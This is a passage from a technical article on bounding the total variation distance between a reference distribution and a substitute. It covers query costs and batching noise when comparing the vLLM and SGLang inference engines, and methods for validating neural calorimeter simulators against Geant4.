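A query gives an engine the beginning of a text. The engine may return one sampled next token, the exact probability of every possible next token, or those probabilities with some random error. Let L be the length of the texts, K the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, and σ the typical relative error of a noisy probability. The table uses L = 500, K = 20, σ = 0.019 and ε = 0.05, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

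| The engine returns | Queries that suffice | In the example | No method needs fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sampled token | L²K/ε² | 2 billion | 4 million |
| Exact probabilities | L/ε² | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (L + L²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 | 200,000 |

With exact probabilities, the user makes one query for each token and multiplies the answers. Testing about 1/ε² texts of L tokens takes L/ε² queries, regardless of K. This is Canonne and Rubinfeld's method, with the probability of each text computed one token at a time.

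With samples alone, the user has to estimate each token's probability by asking for the next token repeatedly. A token with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to appear once. The model writes that token with probability p, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the expected number of attempts, and summing over all K possible tokens gives the factor K.

The extra factor of L comes from multiplying the estimates. If the user makes r queries at each position, the relative variance of the product is about LK/r, so r must be at least about LK to keep the error bounded. Repeating this at L positions takes about L²K queries per text.

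A single sampled token is a very noisy set of probabilities, with 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for the rest. Its relative variance can be as high as K − 1. With noisy probabilities instead of sampled tokens, the relative variance is σ², so σ² replaces K in the formula.

The earlier estimator in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) also uses only next-token samples. It draws texts from Q and estimates each one's probability under both models. A text from Q may contain tokens that are extremely rare under P, and these could take arbitrarily many queries to appear in samples from P. The method therefore mixes a little of the uniform distribution into P, so that no token is too rare. This changes P slightly and makes the number of queries depend on the vocabulary size m, at about L³m/ε⁵.

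For a Qwen model with a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in the example, compared with 2 billion for the new method. Price and colleagues avoid the mixing because their score divides by P(y) + Q(y). If P(y) is tiny compared with Q(y), the score is close to 1 whatever the value of P(y).

Even so, estimating the distance from samples alone is impractical for real engines. In a typical text from the experiment, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so it would take more than a thousand draws to see it once. A simple estimator with 500 draws at every position recovered only a small part of the 0.586.

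### Why long texts need more queries

Price and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed with exact probabilities is the best possible. Their proof uses two models that differ only at the last token. The first few tokens of a text choose one of many blocks, and the text then follows a hidden path specific to that block. At the end of the path, the models either agree or output opposite tokens, so the TV distance is the share of blocks in which they disagree. Estimating this share requires checking about 1/ε² blocks, and finding the end of each hidden path takes about L queries.

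For sampled tokens, the proof uses two models that output a "stay" token with probability 1 − 1/L at each position until they escape. To escape, a model outputs one of K − 1 other tokens, and then it outputs only "stay" until the end. The models differ only in the probabilities they give these K − 1 tokens when they escape. With L = 500, about 63% of texts contain an escape, so the TV distance between the models' texts is about 0.63 times the TV distance between their escape-token distributions.

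Only one query in 500 reveals a draw from the list. Estimating the distance between the lists takes about K/ε² draws, up to a logarithmic factor, by the K/log K bound for finite lists, so the user needs at least about LK/ε² queries. The known method uses L²K/ε², which is larger by a factor of L, and nobody has closed this gap. Price and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the probabilities of individual texts from samples takes on the order of L²/ε² queries, even with two possible tokens. A method that uses fewer queries might therefore have to avoid estimating these probabilities.

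### Noise that looks like distance

An engine can return different probabilities for identical queries. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Each addition involves rounding, so a different order gives a slightly different result.

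Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the server used routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the server took 42 seconds with these routines, compared with 26 seconds without them.

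Noise inflates the estimated distance because the score uses an absolute value, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose we compare an engine with itself, using two sets of token probabilities with independent errors of 1.9%. Over 500 tokens, the two log-probabilities of a text differ by about √(2 × 500) × 0.019 = 0.6. The average score is about 0.23, although the true distance is zero.

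The user can reduce this false distance by querying each position r times and averaging the probabilities. With r = 16, it falls to about 0.06 in the example. Price and colleagues used repetition to compare several routines for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For one pair, the estimated distance kept falling as repetitions increased, because one of the two settings was automatically selecting the other's routine. For another pair, it settled at a positive value, which showed a real difference.

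Averaging alone is slow because the inflation falls only like 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Multilevel averaging gets the same result with less work:

1. Score many texts with r = 1. This gives a precise but inflated average.
2. On fewer texts, compute one score with r = 1 and another with r = 4. Average the change from the first to the second.
3. On fewer still, do the same for the change from r = 4 to r = 16.
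4. Add the three averages. The result has the same expected value as scoring every text with r = 16.

The two scores in each comparison must come from the same text, so that most of the variation between texts cancels. In the version that Price and colleagues analyze, r doubles at each level. This doubles the computation per text but roughly halves the variance of the change, so each level needs about half as many texts as the one before and about the same total computation. This reduces the noise term from L²σ²/ε⁴ to L²σ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

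The practical gain was smaller. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the multilevel method needed up to 4.4 times fewer queries than using one value of r chosen from the same pilot sample of 64 texts, but at most about 1.3 times fewer than using the best single value chosen in hindsight. When an engine's probabilities hardly varied, the multilevel method had no advantage.

Both engines have a function that scores a finished text in one call, but it uses a different code path from text generation. *Vosti* (2026) reports that one of SGLang's configurations uses different numerical algorithms for processing a prompt and for generating new tokens. In Price and colleagues' experiment, SGLang's scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the texts that SGLang had just generated. Using the scoring function for both engines lowered the estimated distance from 0.586 to 0.550, a systematic error that repeating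 the calls would not have corrected.

They therefore replayed each text by making the engine write it again, forcing its choice at every step, and recording the probabilities it computed before each forced choice. With this method, neither engine gave zero probability to any of its own texts.

### vLLM and SGLang

The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. Each engine generated 512 texts of 500 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint," sampling each token from its 20 most likely options. The estimated TV distance between the engines was 0.586. With 1,024 texts in total, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to about 0.04 at 95% confidence.

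A judge who knew both distributions could therefore identify which engine had written a single text 79% of the time. Even if the engines shared their random numbers in the way that made their outputs match most often, they would write the same text only 41% of the time.

The result depended heavily on the conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, 20 most likely tokens | 0.586 |
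| Coding prompt, 20 most likely tokens | 0.37 |
| Story prompt, 5 most likely tokens | 0.86 |
| Story prompt, 100 most likely tokens | 0.45 |
| Original story texts, scored again in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Original story texts, scored again in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

The texts in the last two rows still come from the original batches of 512, so these rows are not TV distances between the engines at the batch sizes shown. They also use probabilities over the 100 most likely tokens instead of 20, so batch size may not explain the whole drop from 0.586. The difference between 0.363 and 0.423 reflects batching, because the texts and the cutoff are the same.

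The engines probably agreed more on code because the model gave its chosen tokens a higher probability there, averaging 0.70 for code and 0.54 for the story. Price and colleagues found that tokens of similar probability showed similar disagreement under both prompts, but they compared only these two prompts in this way.

For texts of 2,000 tokens, the measured distance was 0.677. This figure is less reliable because SGLang did not have enough memory to process all 512 texts together and used different batches for writing and scoring. SGLang gave zero probability to 52% of its own texts. At 500 tokens, this second run gave a distance of 0.541, compared with 0.586 in the first run.

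### How small differences add up

The distance over a whole text is large even though the engines nearly agree on each token. On the story prompt, the engines' log-probabilities for a token typically differed by 0.051, which is a difference of about 5% in probability. If these differences are independent, they add up over 500 tokens to about √500 × 0.051 = 1.14. The TV distance between the engines is then about 0.43, the same as between two normal distributions whose means are 1.14 standard deviations apart.

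The calculation leaves out texts to which one engine gives zero probability. These texts always score 1 and contributed 0.29 of the 0.586. The other 71% of texts averaged about 0.42, close to the calculated value.

The distance these tilts produce grows with the square root of the text's length, as it does for the slight tilts in the transition model. At 50 tokens, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.14. A distance bound of 0.05 would hold for only about six tokens. To meet that bound at 500 tokens, the typical difference per token would have to fall from 5.1% to about 0.6%, and texts with zero probability under one engine would have to be very rare.

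### Choosing a bound

A user who accepts either engine cannot also require a TV distance of at most 0.05 for 500-token stories. Raising the bound to 0.6 would let both engines pass, but the certificate would then allow the probability of a harmful event to rise from 0.01 to 0.61. The user would also have little chance of noticing a worse fault, because the distance cannot exceed 1.

Two engines can produce texts that are a large distance apart without differing in ways the user cares about. Pape and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang on larger models, always choosing the most likely token. For the four models with results from both engines, scores on school mathematics differed by at most 0.15 percentage points, but the gap reached 3.5 points, or about seven questions, on a set of 198 science questions.

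Pape and colleagues traced much of the 16.6-point gap mentioned earlier to the default settings of a third engine, Ollama, which added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalized repetition. Turning off the penalty raised the affected model's mathematics score by 11.7 points. A user would want to catch this kind of fault, but could not use the TV distance to tell it apart from harmless changes in wording.

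One solution is to certify only the property of the output that matters, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether a classifier marks the text as harmful. Processing cannot increase TV, so the distance between these results is at most the distance between the texts, and it may be much smaller. Because each check has only two possible results, the user can also estimate this distance from ordinary samples. The certificate covers only the result that was checked.

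If the exact text matters, the bound has to specify the output length, the prompts, the number of tokens the engine may choose from and the batch size. A user can compare the reference with a second copy of itself under the same conditions to see how much of the distance is noise. Routines unaffected by batch size would remove one source of variation, but two engines could still calculate different probabilities.

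### When KL divergence is infinite

Developers use the KL divergence more often than TV to compare language models, partly because it adds up over the tokens of a text, as it does over the steps of a transition model. TV does not add up this way, so the estimator has to score complete texts.

But the KL divergence can be infinite when each engine keeps only its 20 most likely tokens. Suppose two tokens are almost tied for 20th place, and rounding puts one ahead in vLLM and the other ahead in SGLang. Each engine can then produce a token that the other never produces. If these tokens each have probability 0.001, they add only 0.001 to the TV distance at that step, but they make the KL divergence infinite. In the experiment, 29% of the texts contained a token to which one of the engines gave probability zero.

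Replacing zeros with a small number makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of number. For a token with probability 0.001 under one engine, replacing the other engine's zero with one in a million adds 0.007 to the divergence. Replacing it with one in a trillion adds 0.021, three times as much.

Price and colleagues prefer TV partly because it is robust to small changes in the number of tokens an engine keeps. This is true for a single step, but small changes accumulate over a long text. In their measurements, the distance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 as the number of tokens rose from 5 to 100, without leveling off.

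KL divergence remains useful when both engines give every token a nonzero probability. It keeps growing after TV nears 1, so it can distinguish large differences from larger ones. It also gives an upper bound on TV through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). In the calculation with typical differences of 5.1%, the KL divergence over 500 tokens is about 0.65, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.57 on TV. The calculated TV is 0.43.

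## Learned simulators in particle physics

When a fast particle enters a calorimeter, the dense part of a detector that stops particles and measures their energy, it sets off a shower of secondary particles. Physicists simulate these showers with Geant4, a program that tracks the secondary particles through the material. Simulation takes up the largest share of computing time at the main experiments of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and calorimeters are the slowest part to simulate. A neural network that generates the finished shower directly can be much faster. *CaloClouds II* (Buhmann, Gaede and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of such a network, which ran 6 and 46 times as fast as Geant4 on a single processor.

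Here Geant4 is the reference P, the network is the component Q, and the input is the energy of the incoming particle. A user can run Geant4 as often as needed, but every run uses the computing time that the network was meant to save. Buhmann and colleagues generated 524,000 Geant4 showers for training and another 500,000 to calculate their evaluation scores.

### The CaloChallenge

*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition to build such networks. More than 60 participants contributed 31 models, 23 of them completely distinct. The organizers provided four datasets, which divide the calorimeter into small cells called voxels and list the energy deposited in each.

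| Dataset | Incoming particle | Voxels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, photons | photon | 368 |
| 1, pions | charged pion | 533 |
| 2 | electron | 6,480 |
| 3 | electron | 40,500 |

The organizers compared the models on speed, size and several measures of quality. The quality measures included histograms of single quantities, kernel distances, classifiers that separate a model's showers from the reference's, and a classifier that handles many models at once. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, call the results impressive in accuracy and speed. The quality measures are useful for ranking models, but a high rank does not establish that a model is within a given distance of the reference.

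An average over inputs can also hide errors at high energies. The photon evaluation set has 121,000 showers, but only 1,000 are at the highest energy, 4.2 TeV. A network that was completely wrong at that energy and exact elsewhere would have an average TV distance of 0.008.

### What a classifier can prove

A classifier test trains a network to tell the component's showers from the reference's, then measures its accuracy on new showers. Balanced accuracy, a, is the average of two shares: the generated showers that the classifier labels "generated" and the reference showers that it labels "reference". If A is the event that a shower gets the label "generated", then

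2a − 1 = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q),

because no event's probability can differ by more than the TV distance. The inequality holds however crude the classifier is. For example, if a classifier is right 60% of the time on 10,000 new showers from each source, the observed gap is 0.20. Hoeffding's inequality allows a sampling error of 0.017 at 95% confidence, so the TV distance is at least 0.18. The user can reject the component if the distance bound is 0.05.

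Low classifier accuracy does not prove an upper bound on the distance between P and Q. An accuracy of 50% could mean that Q equals P, or that the classifier had too little data or the wrong architecture. Like the kernel tests, a classifier would fail to detect a component that replays a long enough stored list of Geant4 showers.

Diefenbacher and colleagues describe a partial check on the classifier. If C(y) is its estimate of the probability that shower y came from the reference, then C(y)/(1 − C(y)) estimates the ratio P(y)/Q(y). Weighting the generated showers by this estimate should reproduce the reference's histograms. A visible mismatch shows that the classifier is unreliable. The classifier may have missed some differences even if the histograms match, because errors in the correlations between voxels may not appear in any single histogram.

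Inserting the estimated ratio into the earlier formula for TV, the average over Q of max(0, 1 − P(y)/Q(y)), gives an estimate that can be too high or too low, whereas accuracy on new showers always gives a valid lower bound.

### Why AUC is hard to read as a distance

Physicists often report a classifier's AUC instead of its accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random generated shower as more likely to be generated than a random reference shower, with ties counting half.

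Two components can have the same AUC but different TV distances. One might produce impossible showers half the time and otherwise match Geant4 exactly. Its TV distance is 0.5, and the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.75. Another might produce impossible showers 29% of the time, never produce a type of shower that makes up 29% of Geant4's output, and match Geant4 on everything else. The best possible classifier again has an AUC of 0.75, but the TV distance is 0.29.

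In general, the AUC of any classifier is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, and the AUC of the best possible classifier is at least ½ + TV/2. Solving for TV gives these ranges:

| AUC | TV is at least | TV is at most, if no classifier could do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The middle column holds for every classifier, apart from sampling error. The last column requires the best possible classifier, and a user can't confirm from samples that they have it.

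### A learned likelihood-ratio test

Physicists first developed the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) to search collision data for signs of unknown phenomena. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, apply it to generative networks. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a large sample of N_P outputs from the reference and a smaller sample of N_Q outputs from the component.
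2. Write the component's density as P(y)·exp(f(y)), where f is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. If Q = P, the correct f is zero everywhere.
3. Train f as a classifier between the two samples, with a small penalty on its complexity. With enough data and a flexible enough f, it approaches log(Q(y)/P(y)).
4. Compute

   t = 2·[Σ f(y) − (N_Q/N_P)·Σ (exp(f(y)) − 1)],

   where the first sum runs over the component's sample and the second over the reference's.
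5. Repeat the training many times with new reference samples in place of the component's sample, to find how large t gets by chance.
6. Convert the observed t to a p-value and then to a Z-score. A Z-score of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.16, 3 to about 0.001 and 5 to about 3 in 10 million.

The first sum in t measures how much better the fitted density explains the component's outputs than P does. The second corrects for a fitted density that does not integrate to 1. Computing t on the training data inflates it, but the repetitions in step 5 inflate t in the same way, so the threshold accounts for the inflation.

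Cappelli and colleagues tested two components. The first was a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into outputs through invertible steps, trained on 500,000 samples. Its reference was a mixture of three normal distributions in four dimensions. The second was FlowSim, which generates jets, the sprays of particles produced by proton collisions, and describes each jet by 16 features. Its reference was a conventional simulation with a simplified detector in place of Geant4. The table gives median Z-scores. In the columns marked "swapped", the component serves as the reference and the test samples come from the trusted distribution.

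| Test samples | Flow | Flow, swapped | FlowSim | FlowSim, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 3.70 | 1.93 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 40,000 | 5.93 | 4.05 | | |
| 50,000 | | | 3.82 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | | | 7.08 | 6.47 |
| 200,000 | | | 11.82 | 11.15 |

The flow's TV distance from its reference is the same in every row, but its Z-score rises from 0.39 to 5.93 as the test sample grows. A Z-score measures the evidence against Q = P, not the distance between them. FlowSim almost always fails the test with 200,000 jets. Since the TV distance between samples of N jets is at most N times the distance for a single jet, this failure alone proves only that FlowSim's single-jet distance is at least about 1/200,000. The user could get a much stronger lower bound by counting how often new jets from each source fall where f is positive,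 as in any classifier test.

The highest Z-scores also depend on an extrapolation. Step 5 used 200 repetitions for FlowSim, too few to measure a p-value below 1/201, or a Z-score above about 2.6. For higher Z-scores, Cappelli and colleagues fit a chi-square distribution to the simulated values of t and use its tail. The fit was good in every case they checked, but they do not yet know why.

Z-scores can help compare components when the test size is fixed. In four dimensions with 10,000 test samples, the median Z-score fell from 9.88 to 4.79 to 1.93 as the flow's training set grew from 100,000 to 200,000 to 500,000 samples. In eight dimensions, it rose from 8.88 to 9.90 before falling to 3.01, so more training data did not always improve the score.

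Swapping the reference and the component lowers the scores. Cappelli and colleagues attribute this to flows placing some probability where the true distribution has almost none. Flow samples in those regions are very unusual under the trusted reference, while true samples are less unusual under the flow's broader distribution. With unlimited data, t/(2N_Q) approaches the KL divergence of Q from P, or of P from Q after the swap. Unlike the TV distance, the KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped. For FlowSim, the effect of swapping was within the statistical uncertainty.

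The choice of reference also affects how much computation the test needs. With the trusted simulator as the reference, a user can calibrate the test once and reuse the threshold for every component, but calibration needs many samples that each take a lot of computation. Sampling from a generative network instead takes less computation, but the user has to recalibrate the test for each network.

Cappelli and colleagues suggest using the results to limit how many outputs a user generates. For FlowSim, the median discrepancy stays below 3 standard deviations up to about 40,000 jets. This limit applies only to what NPLM can detect, and an analysis focused on one poorly modeled feature might detect the error in a smaller sample.

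### Cheaper tests

Training a classifier hundreds of times is slow, so physicists also use simpler tests. In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) compare several of these tests. They distort a known reference by a controlled amount and find the smallest distortion that each test detects at the 5% significance level.

Three of the tests compare the two samples one dimension at a time. The sliced Wasserstein test projects them onto random lines, sorts the projected values and averages the gaps between values of the same rank. The sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the same projections but takes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. The mean KS test skips the projections and averages that gap over the original coordinates. Grossi and colleagues compare these with an MMD test and with the Fréchet Gaussian distance, which uses only means and covariances.

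The table gives results for a mixture of five normal distributions in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 samples from each source. "Shift" is the most the distortion can move any coordinate's mean. "Shuffling" is the share of values the distortion rearranges independently in each coordinate. This rearranging weakens the correlations but leaves every one-dimensional histogram unchanged.

| Test | Smallest shift detected | Smallest shuffling detected | Time for 10,000 evaluations |
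|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 2.2% | 338 s |
| Mean KS | 0.005 | none | 155 s |
| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 2.3% | 509 s |
| Fréchet Gaussian | 0.058 | 0.6% | 2,795 s |
| MMD | 0.044 | 1.7% | 13,860 s |

The sliced Wasserstein test did about as well as the MMD test, within the uncertainties, and ran 41 times as fast. The mean KS test was the most sensitive to shifts but did not detect a difference even when shuffling had removed all the correlations. Comparing histograms of one coordinate at a time would also miss the missing correlations.

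The results were similar for three features of simulated gluon jets, after rescaling. The Fréchet distance detected 0.6% shuffling, compared with 5% for sliced Wasserstein, 6% for sliced KS and 8% for MMD. Here sliced Wasserstein took 123 seconds for 1,000 evaluations, while the others took between 1,787 and 4,383 seconds.

None of these tests is close to the theoretical limit. For the mixture, a likelihood-ratio test given both densities detected a shift of 0.0002, more than 20 times smaller than the smallest shift the mean KS test could detect. Some of the tests also cannot detect certain differences at any sample size. The Fréchet distance is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, and the MMD test used a polynomial kernel that compares only the first four moments. Grossi and colleagues recommend the one-dimensional tests for choosing among many models, where speed matters most.

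### Why every fitted model eventually fails

A network trained on a finite sample inherits some of that sample's random error. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, work out when a test will detect this error in the best case, where the model can match the reference exactly. Suppose the model has r parameters and trains on N_train samples.

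1. The fitted parameters scatter around their true values, with covariance F⁻¹/N_train. F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the density responds to small changes in the parameters.
2. If the fitted parameters are off by Δ, the KL divergence is about ½·ΔᵀFΔ. Averaged over training samples, F cancels with its inverse and leaves r/(2·N_train).
3. The evidence against the model, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, grows on average by the KL divergence with each test sample. The best possible test notices the error once the total reaches about 1.

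The best possible test can therefore start to reject the model at about N_train/r test samples, up to a constant factor, which may be far fewer than the number of training samples. Practical tests are less powerful and need more samples. Badaracco and colleagues fit a normal distribution to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples from a normal distribution. Each time, an ordinary test started to reject the fit when the test set became larger than the training set.

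The rejected fits can be very accurate. With two parameters and 100,000 training samples, the average KL divergence is 0.00001, so by Pinsker's inequality the average TV distance is at most 0.0022. The component is well within a distance bound of 0.05 but is still rejected once the test set is large enough.

Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that validation should measure how large the discrepancies are and where they occur. One of their measures is the number of reference samples whose random error would match the component's error. If this number exceeds the size of the training set, they say the component amplifies its training data. For example, a histogram of 100,000 samples in 100 equally likely bins has a typical TV distance of 0.013 from the truth. Reducing this to 0.0022 would take more than 3 million samples, so by this measure the fitted normal distribution amplifies its training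 data at least 30-fold.

Badaracco and colleagues cite the principle that generated samples cannot contain more information than the training data. The fit's extra accuracy is consistent with this principle because it comes from assuming that the reference is normal. If that assumption is wrong, the fit can be less accurate than the histogram.

Amplification is hard to measure without a large sample from the reference. One method compares the generated outputs with the training set using the KS distance. For a training set of 100,000, the expected distance is 0.00288 if the component is as good as a million reference samples (tenfold amplification) and 0.00276 if it is as good as 10 million (hundredfold). The user has to detect a difference of about 4% to tell the two apart.

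### Allowing for the uncertainty of the fit

Badaracco and colleagues propose a test with a weaker null hypothesis, that the reference lies within the statistical uncertainty of the fit. They use a mixture of normal distributions as the learned component because its density and parameter uncertainties are easy to calculate.

1. Fit the mixture to the training samples and calculate the uncertainty of its parameters.
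2. Draw test samples from the reference. Adjust the mixture to fit them as well as possible, with a penalty that grows as the parameters move further outside their uncertainty.
3. Fit the test samples again, this time also allowing 500 local adjustments to the density.
4. Use the improvement from step 2 to step 3 as the test statistic. It measures the mismatch that parameter uncertainty cannot explain.
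5. To set the threshold, treat the fitted mixture as the truth, draw new training and test sets from it, and repeat the whole procedure 100 times.

The fifth step is a bootstrap. An alternative that needs less computation skips the refitting and assumes that the parameter errors are normally distributed. The table shows how large the test set could be before the median p-value fell noticeably below the 0.5 expected under a true null hypothesis. All models had 100,000 training samples. The two problems were an artificial two-dimensional distribution and a four-dimensional summary of simulated jets. For the jets, the table gives the results with at least 256 mixture components.

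| Test | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 10,000 | below 10,000 |
| With uncertainty, normal errors | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| With uncertainty, bootstrap | 200,000, the largest size tried | 20,000 |

Badaracco and colleagues estimate the gain at up to an order of magnitude. In four dimensions, though, even the bootstrap version was reliable only for test sets a fifth the size of the training set.

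A model can fail the test because it is too simple to match the reference, and a mixture of 128 components did visibly worse on the jets. Adding components makes the mixture more flexible but also adds parameters to estimate. The number of parameters per component grows with the square of the dimension, so for the smallest CaloChallenge dataset, with 368 voxels, each component would need about 68,000. The method therefore suits short summaries of a shower better than the full shower.

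Extending the idea to neural networks has had mixed results. Badaracco and colleagues combined 128 flows and allowed for uncertainty in their weights. In two dimensions, the combination still passed with 200,000 test samples, but in four dimensions it failed completely by about 20,000. Including the uncertainty made no difference there, because changing the weights could not correct errors the flows shared.

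To confirm that a model is reliable for a given number of samples, the user also needs at least that many new samples from the reference. The bootstrap requires refitting the model for every repetition, which was too computationally intensive for the flows.

### Compatibility is not a distance bound

A model can be compatible with the reference because it is accurate or because its uncertainty is large. In the one-dimensional experiment, models fitted to 1,000 and 100,000 training samples both passed the new test with a million test samples. The bound on their average TV distance was 0.022 for the smaller training set and 0.0022 for the larger. Training on less data made the model worse but also widened the range of references the test accepts.

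If the model can match the reference exactly, the fit's uncertainty can be converted to a distance. The average KL divergence is r/(2·N_train), where r is the number of parameters, so by Pinsker's inequality the average TV distance is at most ½·√(r/N_train). This bound is 0.031 for the two-dimensional mixture with 64 components (383 parameters) and 0.098 for the four-dimensional mixture with 256 components (3,839 parameters). Compatibility in the four-dimensional case would therefore not support a distance bound of 0.05. Both figures rely on an approximation for large training sets, which the four-dimensional results suggest is poor in that case.

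The new test can show that the model is too simple, but passing it does not prove that the model is flexible enough. As in the robust kernel tests, the null hypothesis is that the component is acceptable, so a pass does not provide the evidence of closeness that passing an equivalence test would.

A user can directly certify a bound for a simpler quantity, such as the total energy of a shower. Suppose we draw 500,000 showers from each of Geant4 and the network and sort them by total energy into 100 bins. With 95% confidence, the true TV distance between the two binned distributions is at most the observed distance plus 0.017, so an observed distance below 0.033 certifies a bound of 0.05. The bound applies only to this histogram and to the mix of incoming energies in the test.

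Even this may not be precise enough. In a measurement of a million collisions, the standard error of an observed share is at most 0.0005. Certifying that the network adds no more error than that to any group of bins would take at least 550 million showers from each source, because with fewer, the sampling allowance alone exceeds 0.0005. Generating that many Geant4 showers would defeat the purpose of training the network.
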